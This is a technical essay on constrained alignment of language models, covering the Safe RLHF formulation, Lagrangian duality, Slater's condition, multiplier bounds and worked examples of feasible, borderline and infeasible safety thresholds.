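# Strict feasibility in the constrained alignment of language models, and what happens when no policy meets every safety constraint

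## Constrained alignment and the meaning of strict feasibility

Constrained alignment methods train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its measured safety above a level that the developer sets. The two aims often conflict. A model that refuses every question is safe but of little use, and a model trained only to satisfy its users may help some of them do harm. Most of the theory behind these methods assumes strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, which means that some policy meets every safety requirement with room to spare.

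### The constrained problem

A prompt $x$ is the text a user sends, and a response $y$ is the complete text the model returns. A policy $\pi$ assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answering $x$ with $y$. A language model is a policy whose probabilities depend on its weights. Constrained training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

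Training uses a learned reward and one or more learned safety scores. The reward $r(x,y)$ estimates how helpful a response is. Developers fit it to human comparisons, typically with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is a logistic function of $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$. Each safety score $s_i(x,y)$ estimates how safe a response is, and developers can fit it to comparisons in the same way. One score might cover toxicity and another privacy. Each has a threshold $b_i$, and the slack $h_i = s_i - b_i$ is the amount by which a response clears it.

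Learned scores are imperfect, and a policy that chases them too far from familiar text can score well while its answers get worse. The objective therefore includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over prompts and the policy's own responses of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree, grows as they separate, and is infinite if $\pi$ gives a response that the reference policy never gives. A weight $\beta > 0$ sets its strength. The standard problem, in the form that Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use, is then

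$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i] \ge 0, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over the prompts in the training distribution and the responses $\pi$ gives to them, so each requirement is an average constraint. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that such a guarantee does not extend to a particular prompt or response.

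### Where the formulation came from

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the formulation to language-model training. It combined constrained Markov decision processes with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model against a reward fitted to human preferences. In a constrained Markov decision process, an older framework, an agent maximises its long-run reward while keeping its long-run costs below given limits. Annotators ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The Peking University group used these data to fit a reward model and a cost model, with a positive cost marking an unsafe response.

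Dai and colleagues first formulated the safety constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response the model could give. They considered that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, and most later papers have done the same. Starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, they ran three rounds of training, and the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also added new preference data, and from the second round researchers included prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from earlier versions of the model.

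### Why use a constraint at all

A simpler approach is to pick a number $c$ and maximise $r + c\,s$. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that such fixed weights are a poor default whenever a requirement must be met.

Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose one wants to minimise $\cos x$ for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is the angle whose sine is exactly $\epsilon$. Replacing the constraint with a weighted penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. For every $c$ below 1 the minimum is at 90 degrees, which violates the constraint. For every $c$ above 1 it is at 0 degrees, which satisfies the constraint but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie. No value of $c$ gives the right answer because the problem is not convex, and training a neural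 network is not convex in the network's weights either.

They also object that choosing a weight takes a lot of computation. A weight sets a rate of exchange between two quantities, and the resulting safety level is only discovered afterwards, so each guess often requires a full training run. In their example of shrinking a network by half, a systematic search took seven runs. Finally, they argue that weights weaken accountability, because lowering one relaxes the safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see that a stated threshold has been lowered.

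Dai and colleagues offer some direct evidence from training with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse on both than the constrained method. Because this was one model and a coarse grid, it is better evidence that a good weight is hard to find than that none exists. The mathematical objection to fixed weights would mostly disappear if one could optimise over all conceivable policies. The problem above is then convex in $\pi$, because a mixture of two policies is again a policy, averages are linear in $\pi$, and the KL divergence is convex. A suitable fixed weight therefore exists under mild conditions, usually strict feasibility, but nobody knows it in advance. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that weights are fine for soft preferences, and that a constraint met on the training data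 may fail on new data.

### Signs and zero points

Throughout, the objective is something to maximise, a higher safety score is better, and a constraint holds when its average slack is zero or more. Many papers work with costs instead. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, require an average cost of at most zero, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) cap the average cost at a chosen limit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, subtract each threshold from its score at the outset, so that their constrained rewards already are slacks. Taking $s = -c$ turns a cost into a safety score and gives these translations:

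| Source | Constraint as written | Slack $h$ | Raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | $\mathbb{E}[c] + d \le 0$ | $-c - d$ | tightens |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | $\mathbb{E}[c] \le d$ | $d - c$ | loosens |
| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | $\mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$ | $\tau - c$ | loosens |
| Du and colleagues | $\mathbb{E}[c] \le 0$ | $-c$ | threshold set to 0 |
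| Latham and Moharrami | $\mathbb{E}[r_2] \ge J_{\min}$ | $r_2 - J_{\min}$ | tightens |
| Li and colleagues | $\mathbb{E}[R_j] \ge 0$ | $R_j$ | tightens (inside $R_j$) |

The letter $d$ has opposite effects in the first two rows, which is an easy way to misread a result.

A threshold also needs a zero point, which comparisons alone don't supply. Adding the same amount to the safety score of every response to a prompt doesn't affect how those responses compare, but it can change whether their average meets the threshold. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to place zero at the boundary between the two. Huang and colleagues measure safety relative to the reference policy, with $h_i = s_i - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s_i] - b_i$, so that these shifts cancel out and $b_i$ is the required improvement. The reference policy then has an average slack of $-b_i$. It violates the constraint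 whenever the developer requires any improvement, so any strictly feasible policy must differ from it.

### Multipliers, the dual function and the duality gap

The usual way to attack a constrained problem is to move the constraints into the objective. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i], \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

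Each multiplier $\lambda_i$, also called a dual variable, is a non-negative weight on the slack of constraint $i$. If a policy violates a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier lowers $L$ without limit. If the policy meets every constraint, the added terms can't be negative, so $L$ is smallest when all the multipliers are zero. Minimising $L$ over $\lambda$ and then maximising over $\pi$ therefore gives the original problem.

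Reversing the order is much more convenient, because with $\lambda$ held constant there are no constraints left. The dual function is the best value of that unconstrained problem, $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$. Huang and colleagues give it in closed form, which can be written as follows, with $r$ and each $h_i$ evaluated at $(x,y)$:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r + \sum_i \lambda_i h_i)/\beta}\Big].$$

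The policy that attains it multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential term, then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. This shifts probability toward responses with a high combined score, and the shift is larger when $\beta$ is small.

The constrained problem has best value $P^\star$, attained by a policy $\pi^\star$. Since $\pi^\star$ meets the constraints, its slack terms are non-negative and $L(\pi^\star, \lambda) \ge P^\star$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the maximum of $L$ over all policies, so $D(\lambda) \ge P^\star$ as well. The lowest of these upper bounds is $D^\star = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda)$, and the duality gap is $D^\star - P^\star$. If the gap is zero and some $\lambda^\star$ attains the minimum, training against the single reward $r + \sum_i \lambda_i^\star h_i$, with the KL penalty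 kept in place, solves the constrained problem. The problem is no longer convex when policies are restricted to those that a model's weights can express, and *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gap may then remain.

When there is no duality gap, a multiplier also measures how much the best achievable value falls when its constraint is tightened. If the developer raises threshold $b_1$ by a small amount $\delta$, the slack of every response in the first constraint falls by $\delta$, so $L(\pi, \lambda^\star)$ falls by $\lambda_1^\star \delta$ for every policy, and so does $D(\lambda^\star)$. Since $D(\lambda^\star)$ equaled the best achievable value before the change and is still an upper bound on it afterward, that value must drop by at least $\lambda_1^\star \delta$. Where the value varies smoothly with the threshold,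 the drop for small $\delta$ is almost exactly this amount. With $\lambda_1^\star = 0.5$, for example, raising the required average safety by 0.1 lowers the best achievable value by at least 0.05. If the multiplier is zero, a small tightening does not change the best achievable value to first order.

### Strictly feasible, borderline and infeasible problems

A problem is strictly feasible if there is a policy $\bar\pi$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}[h_i] > 0$ for every $i$. This policy is called a Slater policy, and its smallest average slack across the constraints is its Slater margin $\xi$. Some authors require only that the slack be positive, while others, including Li and colleagues, require it to be at least some $\xi > 0$. These conditions are equivalent when there are finitely many constraints, because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

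The definition does not involve reward, so the Slater policy can be quite unhelpful. It only has to exist, and it need not be a policy anyone wants to deploy. To illustrate the possible cases, suppose there is a single prompt and a single constraint, and the safest available response scores 2.

- With a threshold of 1 the problem is strictly feasible, since always giving that response leaves a slack of 1.
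- With a threshold of 2 the problem is borderline: always giving a response that scores 2 meets the constraint exactly, and no policy does better.
- With a threshold of 3 the problem is infeasible, as no policy averages more than 2.

With many prompts and one average constraint, the test is hardly more difficult. It averages the scores of the safest response to each prompt and compares the result with the threshold. Latham and Moharrami turn this into a certificate for scores estimated from data. They compute this average from the estimated scores, then subtract the threshold and a bound on the estimation error. If the remainder is positive, strict feasibility holds whenever the error bound does, and the bound holds with high probability. A remainder of zero or less is inconclusive, since it may reflect too little data.

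Several constraints can conflict, so testing them one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one with slacks of 1 and −2 in two constraints and the other with −2 and 1. Each constraint alone is strictly feasible. To meet the first, however, a policy must give the first response at least two thirds of the time, and to meet the second, at most one third. Together they are infeasible. The general test is the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest average slack:

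$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{i}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i].$$

For a finite set of responses, the problem is strictly feasible if the value is positive, borderline if it is zero, and infeasible if it is negative. In the example, the best mixture is half and half, which gives a value of −0.5.

Strict feasibility depends on which policies the maximum ranges over, because the model's weights may be unable to express some of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore state the condition twice, once for all policies and once for those the weights can express. The second version requires extra slack in proportion to the parametrization gap $\nu$, which measures how far the expressible policies fall short of the full set.

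The question matters in practice because developers choose the thresholds and can choose one that no policy meets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. Later methods do have guarantees, but many of the proofs assume that a strictly safe policy exists. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also assume that the developer already has such a policy, a starting model that meets every threshold by a known positive margin. Their method adds the logarithm of each constraint's slack to the objective, which keeps training away from the boundary because the logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero. If no policy has positive slack in every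 constraint, that objective is undefined for every policy and training cannot begin. Other methods can still run in such a case and may produce a decent model, but guarantees derived from strict feasibility no longer apply to it.

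## What strict feasibility guarantees in the theory

When a convex problem is strictly feasible, there is no duality gap, some finite multiplier minimizes the dual function, and every optimal multiplier lies below a computable bound. Papers on constrained alignment often group these three guarantees under the name "strong duality", but without strict feasibility, one can fail while another holds.

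Write $f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the objective. A zero gap means that $D(\lambda)$ comes as close as one likes to the best constrained value $P^\star$. It does not follow that any single choice of weights reproduces the constrained optimum. For that, some finite $\lambda^\star$ has to reach the minimum, and then

$$P^\star = D(\lambda^\star) \;\ge\; L(\pi^\star,\lambda^\star) = P^\star + \sum_i \lambda_i^\star\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[h_i] \;\ge\; P^\star.$$

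Both ends of the chain equal $P^\star$, so every step is an equality. The constrained optimum $\pi^\star$ therefore maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$, and any constraint that $\pi^\star$ satisfies strictly has a multiplier of zero.

The KL penalty makes the maximiser unique; without it, policies can tie. Suppose one response has reward 1 and slack −1, and another has reward 0 and slack 1. The best policy that meets the constraint mixes them equally, and the optimal multiplier is 0.5. But at that multiplier both responses have a combined score of 0.5, so training against that score gives the right policy no advantage over one that always gives the unsafe response.

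A larger optimal multiplier can take more updates to find. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove an upper bound on the number of multiplier updates needed to get near the optimum. The bound is proportional to the squared distance between the starting multiplier and the optimal one, so if the search starts at zero, doubling the optimal multiplier quadruples the bound.

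### The best value as the thresholds move

The clearest way to see where these guarantees come from is to ask how the best achievable value changes as the developer shifts the thresholds. The perturbation function records this:

$$P(\delta) = \max_\pi \{\, f(\pi) : \mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i] \ge \delta_i,\; i = 1,\dots,m \,\}.$$

A positive $\delta_i$ tightens constraint $i$, and a negative one loosens it, so $P(0) = P^\star$. By convention, $P(\delta) = -\infty$ when no policy meets the shifted constraints. Tightening a constraint can only remove feasible policies, so $P$ never rises as $\delta$ increases.

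The dual function has a simple relationship to this graph. A policy with average slacks $\delta_i$ contributes $f(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i$ to the Lagrangian, so $D(\lambda)$ is the largest value of $P(\delta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\delta_i$ over all shifts. Rearranged,

$$P(\delta) \le D(\lambda) - \sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

With one constraint, the right-hand side is a straight line of slope $-\lambda$ that lies on or above the graph of $P$ and has height $D(\lambda)$ at zero shift. Minimising the dual function means tilting this line to make that height as low as possible. There is no duality gap if the height can be brought arbitrarily close to $P(0)$. If one of these lines touches the graph at zero shift, its steepness is a finite multiplier that attains the minimum.

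For the alignment problem, $P$ is concave, meaning that a straight segment between two points of its graph never rises above the graph. This follows from the problem's convexity. Mixing the best policies for two shifts gives a policy that meets the weighted average of their thresholds, and its objective is at least the same weighted average of their objectives.

A concave function has a touching line of finite slope at any point inside the region where it is finite, but at the edge the only touching line may be vertical. Strict feasibility keeps zero away from the edge. A Slater policy with margin $\xi$ still meets the constraints after the developer raises every threshold by $\xi$, so $P$ is finite for some distance on both sides of zero.

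Maximising $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$ is a simple problem without strict feasibility. Only $x = 0$ satisfies the constraint, so the best value is 0. If the constraint loosens to $x^2 \le u$, the best value becomes $\sqrt{u}$. Loosening by 0.01 gains 0.1, a rate of 10 per unit, and loosening by 0.0001 gains 0.01, a rate of 100 per unit. The rate grows without bound as $u$ shrinks, so no finite multiplier can match it. The dual function is $1/(4\lambda)$, which approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so the problem has no duality gap but also no optimal multiplier.

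Iancu (2025), in *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions*, gives the standard algebraic proof, which isolates the step that needs strict feasibility. Translated to maximisation, it compares two sets. One contains every combination of slacks and objective value that some policy reaches or exceeds, and the other contains the combinations with zero slack and an objective above $P^\star$. These sets are convex and have no point in common, so a plane separates them. In other words, there are non-negative numbers $\mu$ and $\tilde\lambda_i$, not all zero, such that

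$$\mu f(\pi) + \sum_i \tilde\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i] \le \mu P^\star \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

If $\mu$ is positive, dividing by it gives $D(\tilde\lambda/\mu) \le P^\star$. Since the dual function is never below $P^\star$, the two are equal, and $\tilde\lambda/\mu$ is an optimal multiplier. The proof uses strict feasibility only to rule out $\mu = 0$, the case of the vertical line. In that case, the inequality becomes $\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i] \le 0$ for every policy, including the Slater policy. Because the Slater policy has positive slack in every constraint, every $\tilde\lambda_i$ would have to be zero too, which contradicts the choice of numbers.

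### Why constrained reinforcement learning has no gap

The mixing argument is harder to make when an agent acts over many steps. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is still zero under Slater's condition, and later work on language models relies on their theorem. In their setting, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives several bounded rewards, and moves to a new state. The objective $V_0(\pi)$ is the expected total of the main reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each constraint requires another such total, $V_i(\pi)$, to be at least a threshold $c_i$.

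This problem is not convex in the policy, because early actions affect which states the agent reaches later. Suppose an agent earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for going left twice in a row, and going right ends the episode with no reward. A policy that always goes left earns 1, and one that always goes right earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that goes left with probability 1/2 at each step. This policy earns 1/4 on average, which is less than 1/2, the average of the two original policies' returns.

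Paternain and colleagues start from a known result in convex analysis that there is no duality gap if Slater's condition holds and the perturbation function $P$ is concave. They therefore need to prove that $P$ is concave. Take two shifts $\delta^1$ and $\delta^2$ and a weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If no policy meets the constraints under one of the shifts, $P$ is $-\infty$ there and the concavity inequality holds trivially. Otherwise, let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the best policies for the two shifts. It is enough to find a policy $\pi_\theta$ for which every total, including $V_0$, is the weighted average of the totals for $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$.

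They find it by describing a policy through its occupation measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Because the rewards are bounded, one can exchange the sum over time with the integral over states and actions, and the totals become

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_i(\pi) = \int r_i(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)\,ds\,da.$$

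Each total is linear in $\rho_\pi$, even though it isn't linear in $\pi$. The remaining ingredient, which they take from earlier work, is that the occupation measures that policies can produce form a convex set. So $\theta\rho_{\pi_1} + (1-\theta)\rho_{\pi_2}$ is the occupation measure of some policy, and that policy is $\pi_\theta$. By linearity it meets the thresholds shifted by $\theta\delta^1 + (1-\theta)\delta^2$, and hence

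$$P(\theta\delta^1 + (1-\theta)\delta^2) \ge V_0(\pi_\theta) = \theta P(\delta^1) + (1-\theta)P(\delta^2).$$

In the left-right example with equal weights, $\pi_\theta$ goes left or right with equal probability at the first step and always goes left at the second, since only the always-left policy reaches the second step. It earns 1/2, as it should.

If a language model's whole response counts as a single action, there are no later states, and mixing policies means averaging their response probabilities for each prompt. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action, the difficulty in the example returns, because averaging two models' next-token probabilities doesn't generally average their expected scores. Using the occupation measure solves this problem too.

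Their theorem has no KL term in its objective, so it doesn't apply directly to alignment, but it is easy to extend. The KL penalty of a mixture of two policies is at most the weighted average of their separate penalties, so the equality in the last display becomes another "at least", which is the direction the proof needs. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024), whose method trains for helpfulness and then for safety, takes its zero-gap lemma from this line of work. Its objective includes the KL penalty, so the argument should include this extra step.

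The theorem also doesn't provide a way to solve the problem. Paternain and colleagues note that evaluating the dual function requires maximising over all policies, which is intractable in general. The dual function is easier to evaluate in alignment because it has a closed form.

### A bound on the multipliers

Suppose the problem is strictly feasible, and let $\bar\pi$ be a Slater policy with margin $\xi$ and a finite objective. (An infinite KL penalty would make the bound vacuous.) Then

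$$\begin{aligned}
f(\pi^\star) &= D(\lambda^\star) \\
&\ge L(\bar\pi, \lambda^\star) \\
&= f(\bar\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i^\star\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}[h_i] \\
&\ge f(\bar\pi) + \xi \sum_i \lambda_i^\star .
\end{aligned}$$

The opening equality combines the zero gap with the fact that $\lambda^\star$ attains the minimum. The next line holds because $D(\lambda^\star)$ is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, and $\bar\pi$ is one of them. The third writes out the Lagrangian. The last uses the Slater margin: every average slack of $\bar\pi$ is at least $\xi$, and no multiplier is negative. Rearranging gives

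$$\sum_i \lambda_i^\star \le \frac{f(\pi^\star) - f(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

Wachi and colleagues state this bound for a single safety constraint and credit it to earlier work by Ding and colleagues on constrained Markov decision processes. The numerator is the loss in the objective from using the Slater policy instead of the best one. For a fixed loss, the bound grows without limit as the margin falls to zero. If the loss is 4, the multipliers sum to at most 4 when the margin is 1, at most 40 when it is 0.1, and at most 4,000 when it is 0.001.

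The multiplier can be small even when its bound is large. As a problem approaches the borderline, fewer policies meet the constraints, and $\pi^\star$ and $\bar\pi$ may move closer together, which would shrink the numerator too. But nobody knows $f(\pi^\star)$ before solving the problem, so a developer has to substitute something known to be at least as large, such as the highest possible reward. That number does not shrink, so the bound available in advance grows like $1/\xi$.

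Any Slater policy gives a valid bound on the sum of the multipliers, but the safest one doesn't always give the tightest bound. A policy with a margin of 2 and an objective value 6 below the optimum limits the sum to 3, while one with a margin of only 0.5 and a value 1 below the optimum limits it to 2.

After its first line, the derivation holds for any non-negative $\lambda$, optimal or not, which gives $\sum_i \lambda_i \le (D(\lambda) - f(\bar\pi))/\xi$. The set of multipliers that keep the dual function below a given level is therefore bounded. *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (2007) relies on this kind of boundedness. It analyses methods that update multipliers with a constant step size and average the solutions produced along the way, and it bounds how far the average can violate the constraints after each iteration.

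No such bound is available without strict feasibility. If no policy has positive slack in every constraint, the earlier separation argument gives non-negative weights $w_i$, summing to 1, with $\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i] \le 0$ for every policy. Adding a positive multiple of $w$ to the multipliers can't raise the Lagrangian of any policy, so it can't raise the dual function. Therefore, if $\lambda^\star$ is optimal, so is $\lambda^\star + c\,w$ for every $c > 0$. This means a problem that is not strictly feasible has either no optimal multiplier or arbitrarily large ones.

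Without strict feasibility, optimal multipliers can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a prompt has two responses, one with slacks of 1 and −1 in two constraints and the other with −1 and 1. Only an equal mixture meets both constraints, and it meets them exactly. Because the second slack is always the negative of the first, the dual function depends only on $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$. Adding the same positive amount, however large, to both optimal multipliers therefore gives another optimal pair.

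### When less than strict feasibility is enough

Slater's condition is stricter than necessary for linear constraints. According to Iancu, if a constraint function is linear, possibly with a constant added, the constraint only needs to hold, even with no room to spare, at some point in the relative interior of the problem's domain, which is the part away from its edges. Average constraints qualify because they are linear in the policy. How much this weaker requirement helps depends on the KL penalty.

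Without the penalty, and with finitely many prompts and responses, the problem is a linear programme. If any policy meets the constraints, there is no duality gap and a finite multiplier is optimal, even in a borderline problem.

With the penalty, a policy is in the relative interior only if it gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can give. The weaker condition therefore holds when some policy meets the constraints without ruling out any of those responses. The mirror-image example meets this condition when the reference policy can give both responses, because the equal mixture can give both too. It therefore has finite optimal multipliers even though it has no strictly feasible policy. The condition usually fails when a threshold is set exactly at the score of the safest response, because a policy can then meet the threshold only by ruling out every less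 safe response.

The smallest case of this kind has a safe response with reward 0 and slack 0, and an unsafe one with reward 1 and slack −1. The reference policy gives each half the time, and the only policy that meets the constraint always gives the safe response. With no KL penalty the dual function is the larger of 0 and $1 - \lambda$, which reaches the best constrained value, 0, at $\lambda = 1$. With the penalty, the best constrained value is $-\beta\ln 2$ and the dual function is

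$$D(\lambda) = \beta \ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{(1-\lambda)/\beta}\right).$$

As $\lambda$ grows, this falls toward $-\beta \ln 2$ but stays above it at every finite $\lambda$. The policy that maximises the Lagrangian reweights the reference probabilities by an exponential factor, and a finite factor can make the unsafe response very rare but never impossible. The penalty is therefore the reason no finite multiplier attains the limit.

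The gap is still zero in this example, for a reason that applies to any model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length. Such a model has finitely many possible prompts and responses, so its policies form a convex set that is also compact, meaning that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. Sion's minimax theorem applies to functions that are concave in one variable and convex in the other. If the first variable ranges over a compact convex set and the second over any convex set, then under mild continuity conditions, maximising over the first and minimising over the second gives the same value in either order. The Lagrangian satisfies the continuity conditions, and it is concave in the policy and linear in the multipliers. One order gives $P^\star$ and the other gives $D^\star$, so they are equal even without Slater's condition. The theorem does not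 guarantee that optimal multipliers exist, because the multipliers range over an unbounded set. The equality also holds for infeasible problems, where both values are $-\infty$.

The perturbation function $P$ gives a more direct explanation of the zero gap. A gap would require $P$ to jump at zero, so that arbitrarily small violations still improved the objective by a fixed amount. But any sequence of policies whose violations shrink to zero has a convergent subsequence. The limit of that subsequence meets the constraints, and its objective is at least as high as the limit of the subsequence's objectives, so the same improvement is available without any violation. Iancu gives a related result for convex problems whose near-optimal solutions form compact sets. It guarantees a zero gap and an optimal solution, but it also does not establish whether an optimal multiplier exists.

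### A convex problem with a true gap

Without compactness, convexity does not prevent a gap. The standard example is to minimise $e^{-x}$ subject to $x^2/y \le 0$, with $y$ positive. Both functions are convex. The constraint forces $x = 0$, so the best value is 1. Because this is a minimisation, the dual function takes the smallest value of the Lagrangian,

$$\inf_{x,\; y>0}\left(e^{-x} + \lambda\,\frac{x^2}{y}\right).$$

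Setting $y = x^3$ turns the expression into $e^{-x} + \lambda/x$, which goes to 0 as $x$ grows. The original expression can't be negative, so the dual function is 0 for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The best dual value is 0, and the gap is 1.

Slater's condition fails here because $x^2/y$ is never negative. Compactness also fails, and this causes the best value to jump. If the constraint loosens to $x^2/y \le u$ for any positive $u$, however small, $x$ can be arbitrarily large as long as $y$ is large enough, so the best value drops from 1 to 0. The points that approach this value grow without bound and have no limit. Iancu uses the same problem with $y \ge 1$ and gets the same gap, so the open boundary at $y = 0$ is not the cause.

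An alignment problem with infinitely many responses could have the same defect. Suppose a safe response has reward 0 and slack 0, and for each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ there is another response with reward 1 and slack $-1/k$. With no KL penalty, the best policy that meets the constraint has value 0. If the developer loosens the threshold by any positive amount, responses with large enough $k$ become acceptable and the value jumps to 1. The dual function is 1 for every multiplier $\lambda$, because the weighted violation $\lambda/k$ approaches 0 as $k$ grows. This can't happen with a finite number of responses, because one of the violations is then the smallest.

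A KL penalty also closes the gap, provided the reference policy sometimes gives the safe response. The reference probabilities sum to one, so they shrink toward zero as $k$ grows, and the penalty grows without limit for a policy that concentrates on responses with ever larger $k$. Loosening the threshold slightly then improves the objective only slightly. There is still no finite optimal multiplier, for the same reason as in the two-response example.

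## Feasible, borderline and infeasible thresholds in a worked example

With a single average constraint, the slope of the dual function rises towards a limit as the multiplier grows, and this slope shows whether a finite optimal multiplier exists. If the limit is positive, the function reaches its minimum at a finite multiplier. If the limit is negative, the function falls without bound. If the limit is zero, the function levels off, normally without reaching its lowest value. These results follow from the closed form for $D(\lambda)$, which takes only a few lines to derive when there are finitely many prompts and responses.

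### Deriving the closed form

Fix a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. The Lagrangian is an average over prompts, and once the constraint has moved into the objective, nothing ties the response probabilities for one prompt to those for another. One can therefore maximise it for each prompt separately. For a prompt $x$, write $v(y) = r(x,y) + \lambda h(x,y)$ for the combined score of response $y$, and define

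$$Z_\lambda(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

Call $\pi_\lambda$ the tilted policy, since it tilts the reference probabilities. Taking logarithms in its definition gives $v(y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \ln Z_\lambda(x)$. Now average this over the responses of any policy $\pi$ and subtract that policy's KL penalty. For each prompt,

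$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$. So the maximum is $\beta \ln Z_\lambda(x)$, and only the tilted policy attains it. Averaging over prompts gives $D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_\lambda(x)]$, which is the closed form stated earlier.

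*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves the formula this way, while Huang and colleagues derive it from a general result of Donsker and Varadhan. Neither derivation needs strict feasibility. Huang and colleagues assume it only for the claim that minimising $D$ solves the constrained problem. One can therefore compute and plot $D$ even for a threshold that no policy meets.

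For a fixed $\lambda$, the tilted policy doesn't depend on the threshold $b$. Since $h = s - b$, raising $b$ multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z_\lambda(x)$. So the scores, the reference policy and $\beta$ determine a single path of policies, with one policy for each $\lambda$. The threshold only determines how far along that path the constrained optimum lies.

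### The slope and its limit

Differentiating $\beta \ln Z_\lambda(x)$ with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\beta\,\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{h(x,y)}{\beta}\, e^{v(y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi_\lambda(y \mid x)\, h(x,y).$$

Averaged over prompts, this is the tilted policy's average slack, so $D'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[h]$. Differentiating again gives

$$D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\lambda(\cdot \mid x)}\big(h(x,y)\big).$$

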